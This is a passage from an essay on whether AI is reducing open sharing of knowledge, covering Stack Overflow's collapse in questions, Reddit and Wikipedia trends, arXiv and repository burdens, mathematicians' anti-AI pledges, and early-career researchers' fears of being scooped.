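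The example leaves out the risk that somebody overtakes her even if she waits. If the probability of that is $q$, waiting is worth $-15q$, and she should wait only if $p - q$ is more than two thirds. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, posting is worth −2 and waiting −6, so she should post. A developer that tries its model on thousands of well-known problems raises $q$, which can make people publish sooner.

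In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

She could also post the theorem but leave out her ideas for extending it. How much she loses by being overtaken depends on how universities hire. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records, and to give more weight to talks, discussion and mentoring when hiring. If our researcher lost less than 10 by being overtaken, she would post the theorem however likely that was to happen.

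### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best measurements of people sharing less come from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions in public. It belongs to a network of sites that supplied 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, according to *Good Question!* (2026).

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with that on similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Noroozian and colleagues summarise the result as a 25% fall in Stack Overflow's activity within six months, relative to sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most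 widely used programming languages fell the most. This also points to ChatGPT as the cause, because models are trained on the most examples of those languages.

The fall has since become much larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
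| 2022 | 1,336,266 | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | – |

The site received 207,204 questions in its busiest month, March 2014, and 1,442 in July 2026.

AI didn't cause all of this. The number of questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Users had long complained of hostile moderators, and in one sample of 968 posts by newcomers, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content make it impossible to blame AI alone.

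But if Stack Overflow had kept losing questions at its 2020–2022 rate, about 15% a year, it would have received roughly 820,000 in 2025 instead of 109,000. Hostile moderation was already a problem when the site still got more than a million questions a year, so it doesn't easily explain why the decline sped up. AI probably caused most of the later decline. According to Techzine, Stack Overflow objects that the number of questions is a poor measure. This is partly fair because people can still read the millions of old answers, but those answers will gradually go out of date.

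Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which questions disappeared first. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but these are shares of a shrinking total. If the Python figures held for the whole site, programmers asked roughly 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and at most 59,000 in 2025, so the sharing of difficult knowledge also fell sharply.

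### Reddit and private chats

Posting hasn't fallen everywhere as it did on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared the number of posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as on law or personal finance, with the number in 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. It covered the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The true figure could be lower, but the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

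Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and showed how easily an old trend can look like a new effect. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things in simple terms, fell by 18% after the release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. Ibrahim and Zaki make a similar objection to the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow, because a comparison with other websites can't exclude causes that affected only Stack Overflow. They are right about the first six months, but the later fall is too far below the site's earlier trend for this to explain it.

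Both results could be correct. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see if it works, whereas someone with a legal problem may want to hear from a person who has had the same problem. AI's effect on Reddit may also have come later. Posts asking for advice were up by 24% in 2024 and 2025, but Google had begun to license Reddit's content by then, so the causes are hard to separate.

When programmers stop asking questions in public, the questions and answers move into private chats with AI chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) warned in the first version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, that this would leave less open data for people and future models to learn from. The company that runs the chatbot may still be able to train on the conversation, depending on the user's settings. This supports Williams's case for calling AI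 training a form of enclosure, because a company may now be the only one that can learn from the new answers, even though the old ones on Stack Overflow are still free.

Research papers are less vulnerable to this kind of loss. People who ask questions can get answers from a chatbot, but a mathematician who posts a proof wants credit, which a private chat can't provide. Informal sharing is more at risk, including among people who still publish finished work. *Coding Alone?* followed individuals on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that their output had become less closely tied to public activity such as reviewing and commenting. AI is a plausible reason, but the study doesn't establish it.

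### Wikipedia's readers and the bots on repositories

PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while crawlers pushed its total traffic up. Crawlers account for 65% of the traffic that costs the Wikimedia projects the most to serve, according to Noroozian and colleagues.

The 8% figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI drove readers away. But there is good evidence that AI can. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 people, also reported by PPC Land, AI summaries in Google's search results cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared.

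So far there is only weak evidence for Molly White's fear that fewer readers will mean fewer Wikipedia editors. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study that found only "bounded effects" on contributions to the site.

Scraping bots are a more immediate problem for university repositories, which store their researchers' papers. MBLWHOI Library's *Open Access Week 2025* (2025) cites a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories in which more than 90% of the repositories that answered reported scraping bots, and about two thirds had suffered slowdowns or outages. Repositories with problems may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't show how many of the bots were collecting data for AI developers, because many bots don't identify their operators.

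The survey also doesn't show that researchers deposited fewer papers. Website operators have cut back on sharing more clearly than the people who write for their sites. Noroozian and colleagues cite research that recorded a significant rise in sites restricting crawlers, though these sites are still open to human readers.

### The burden on reviewers

Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, says AI can be very useful but that the benefit is getting small "compared to the huge mess around it". The Association for Human Mathematics describes an "explosion" in submissions with AI co-authors but gives no figures.

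A bad paper can also waste other researchers' time after it appears. One doctoral student or postdoc described an AI-written paper closely related to their own project. They couldn't understand its main theorem, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly. Their project had been stuck for several weeks.

arXiv's limit on submissions and Wikipedia's ban on most AI-written text are responses to AI, so there is little doubt about the cause. arXiv's limit is easier to enforce, because staff only have to count papers. Wikipedia's editors have to judge whether a person wrote each passage, which is slow work, and Noroozian and colleagues expect small communities to find it especially hard.

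But limiting each author's submissions can't do much about an increase that comes from many authors. Very few mathematicians post papers at an extreme rate, and submissions have kept rising despite the limit. Stricter rules would keep out more bad work, but they would also stop some people from sharing good work.

### What mathematicians have pledged

The Association for Human Mathematics has organised the most visible refusal to cooperate with AI companies. Its announcement (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) invited anyone to join for free if they made two public commitments. According to the more detailed wording in the association's *Members*, members promise not to provide commercial AI companies with technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI, including referee reports and lecture notes. Those who join its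 "AI-free caucus" promise not to use AI models in their research at all.

According to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), the association grew from 808 members in early October 2026 to 1,008 on 21 October, and 654 of them had made the AI-free promise. People join by signing publicly, and their membership does not bind any journal or university.

The three pledges withdraw members' labour and endorsement from companies, but none requires members to stop posting papers. A member who refuses to advise OpenAI can still put a proof on arXiv, where OpenAI can download it. The pledges could even protect the supply of open papers if they reduce the number of careless AI-written papers.

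Other mathematicians have done the opposite. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a "fantastic tool" at this stage of his career and has used it to prove new theorems, formalise them and write software.

### What early-career mathematicians say

Younger researchers have more to lose. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters said AI had made them less motivated, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026)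 reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

If many of them left, they would stop contributing papers altogether. But people who say they may leave a career often stay. Brandenberger and colleagues sent the survey out through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. They say it isn't rigorous science. The question about staying didn't ask for a reason, although the survey was about AI. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers, and the release may have made the mood worse.

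None of the multiple-choice questions asked directly whether people were sharing less. The evidence on that comes from written comments, about half of which Brandenberger and colleagues published, chosen at random. At least four describe holding something back or feeling pressure to do so:

- One person expected to share ongoing work less openly and was already reluctant to post even preprints on social media.
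- Another wrote, "I am now afraid to share my ongoing work with people", which they used to love doing.
- A third thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper.
- A fourth said it had become impossible to publish partial results, because somebody might quickly publish the full solution.

The last comment describes almost exactly the choice in our example. We can't tell from four comments how common such behaviour is, but they do show what people fear, which is mostly that someone with a good model will hear about a problem and solve it first. In one case, a laboratory showed its unfinished work to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. The AI didn't need to have been trained on the laboratory's work, because the student could type in the problem.

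Neither forbidding training in a licence nor paying authors for their papers would prevent this. It might help if people asked around before starting on a problem, as one respondent suggested, or if universities gave more credit to whoever posed it. Another respondent cares more about training rights. They want their preprints open to everyone but don't consent to AI training, and would like arXiv to reconsider its licences.

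### What people are still posting

So far, the number of papers shows no sign of falling. Submissions to arXiv are still rising, especially in mathematics. Public collections of data and proofs, such as the Protein Data Bank, are growing too. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, which members of the Lean community have checked by computer.

Some of this growth comes from AI, so it may hide a decline in what people contribute. If a researcher used to write two papers a year and now writes three with AI, the total rises even if she leaves her best ideas out of all three. And 17 million lines of code that nobody has yet understood are not a substitute for a clear explanation by the person who found the proof.

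Researchers could measure this kind of withdrawal. They could compare how many mathematics papers from before and after 2026 end with open problems or announce partial results. They could also check whether people wait longer between giving a talk and posting the paper. arXiv already offers its papers for bulk download, which helps AI developers and would also let researchers study whether authors are becoming more secretive.
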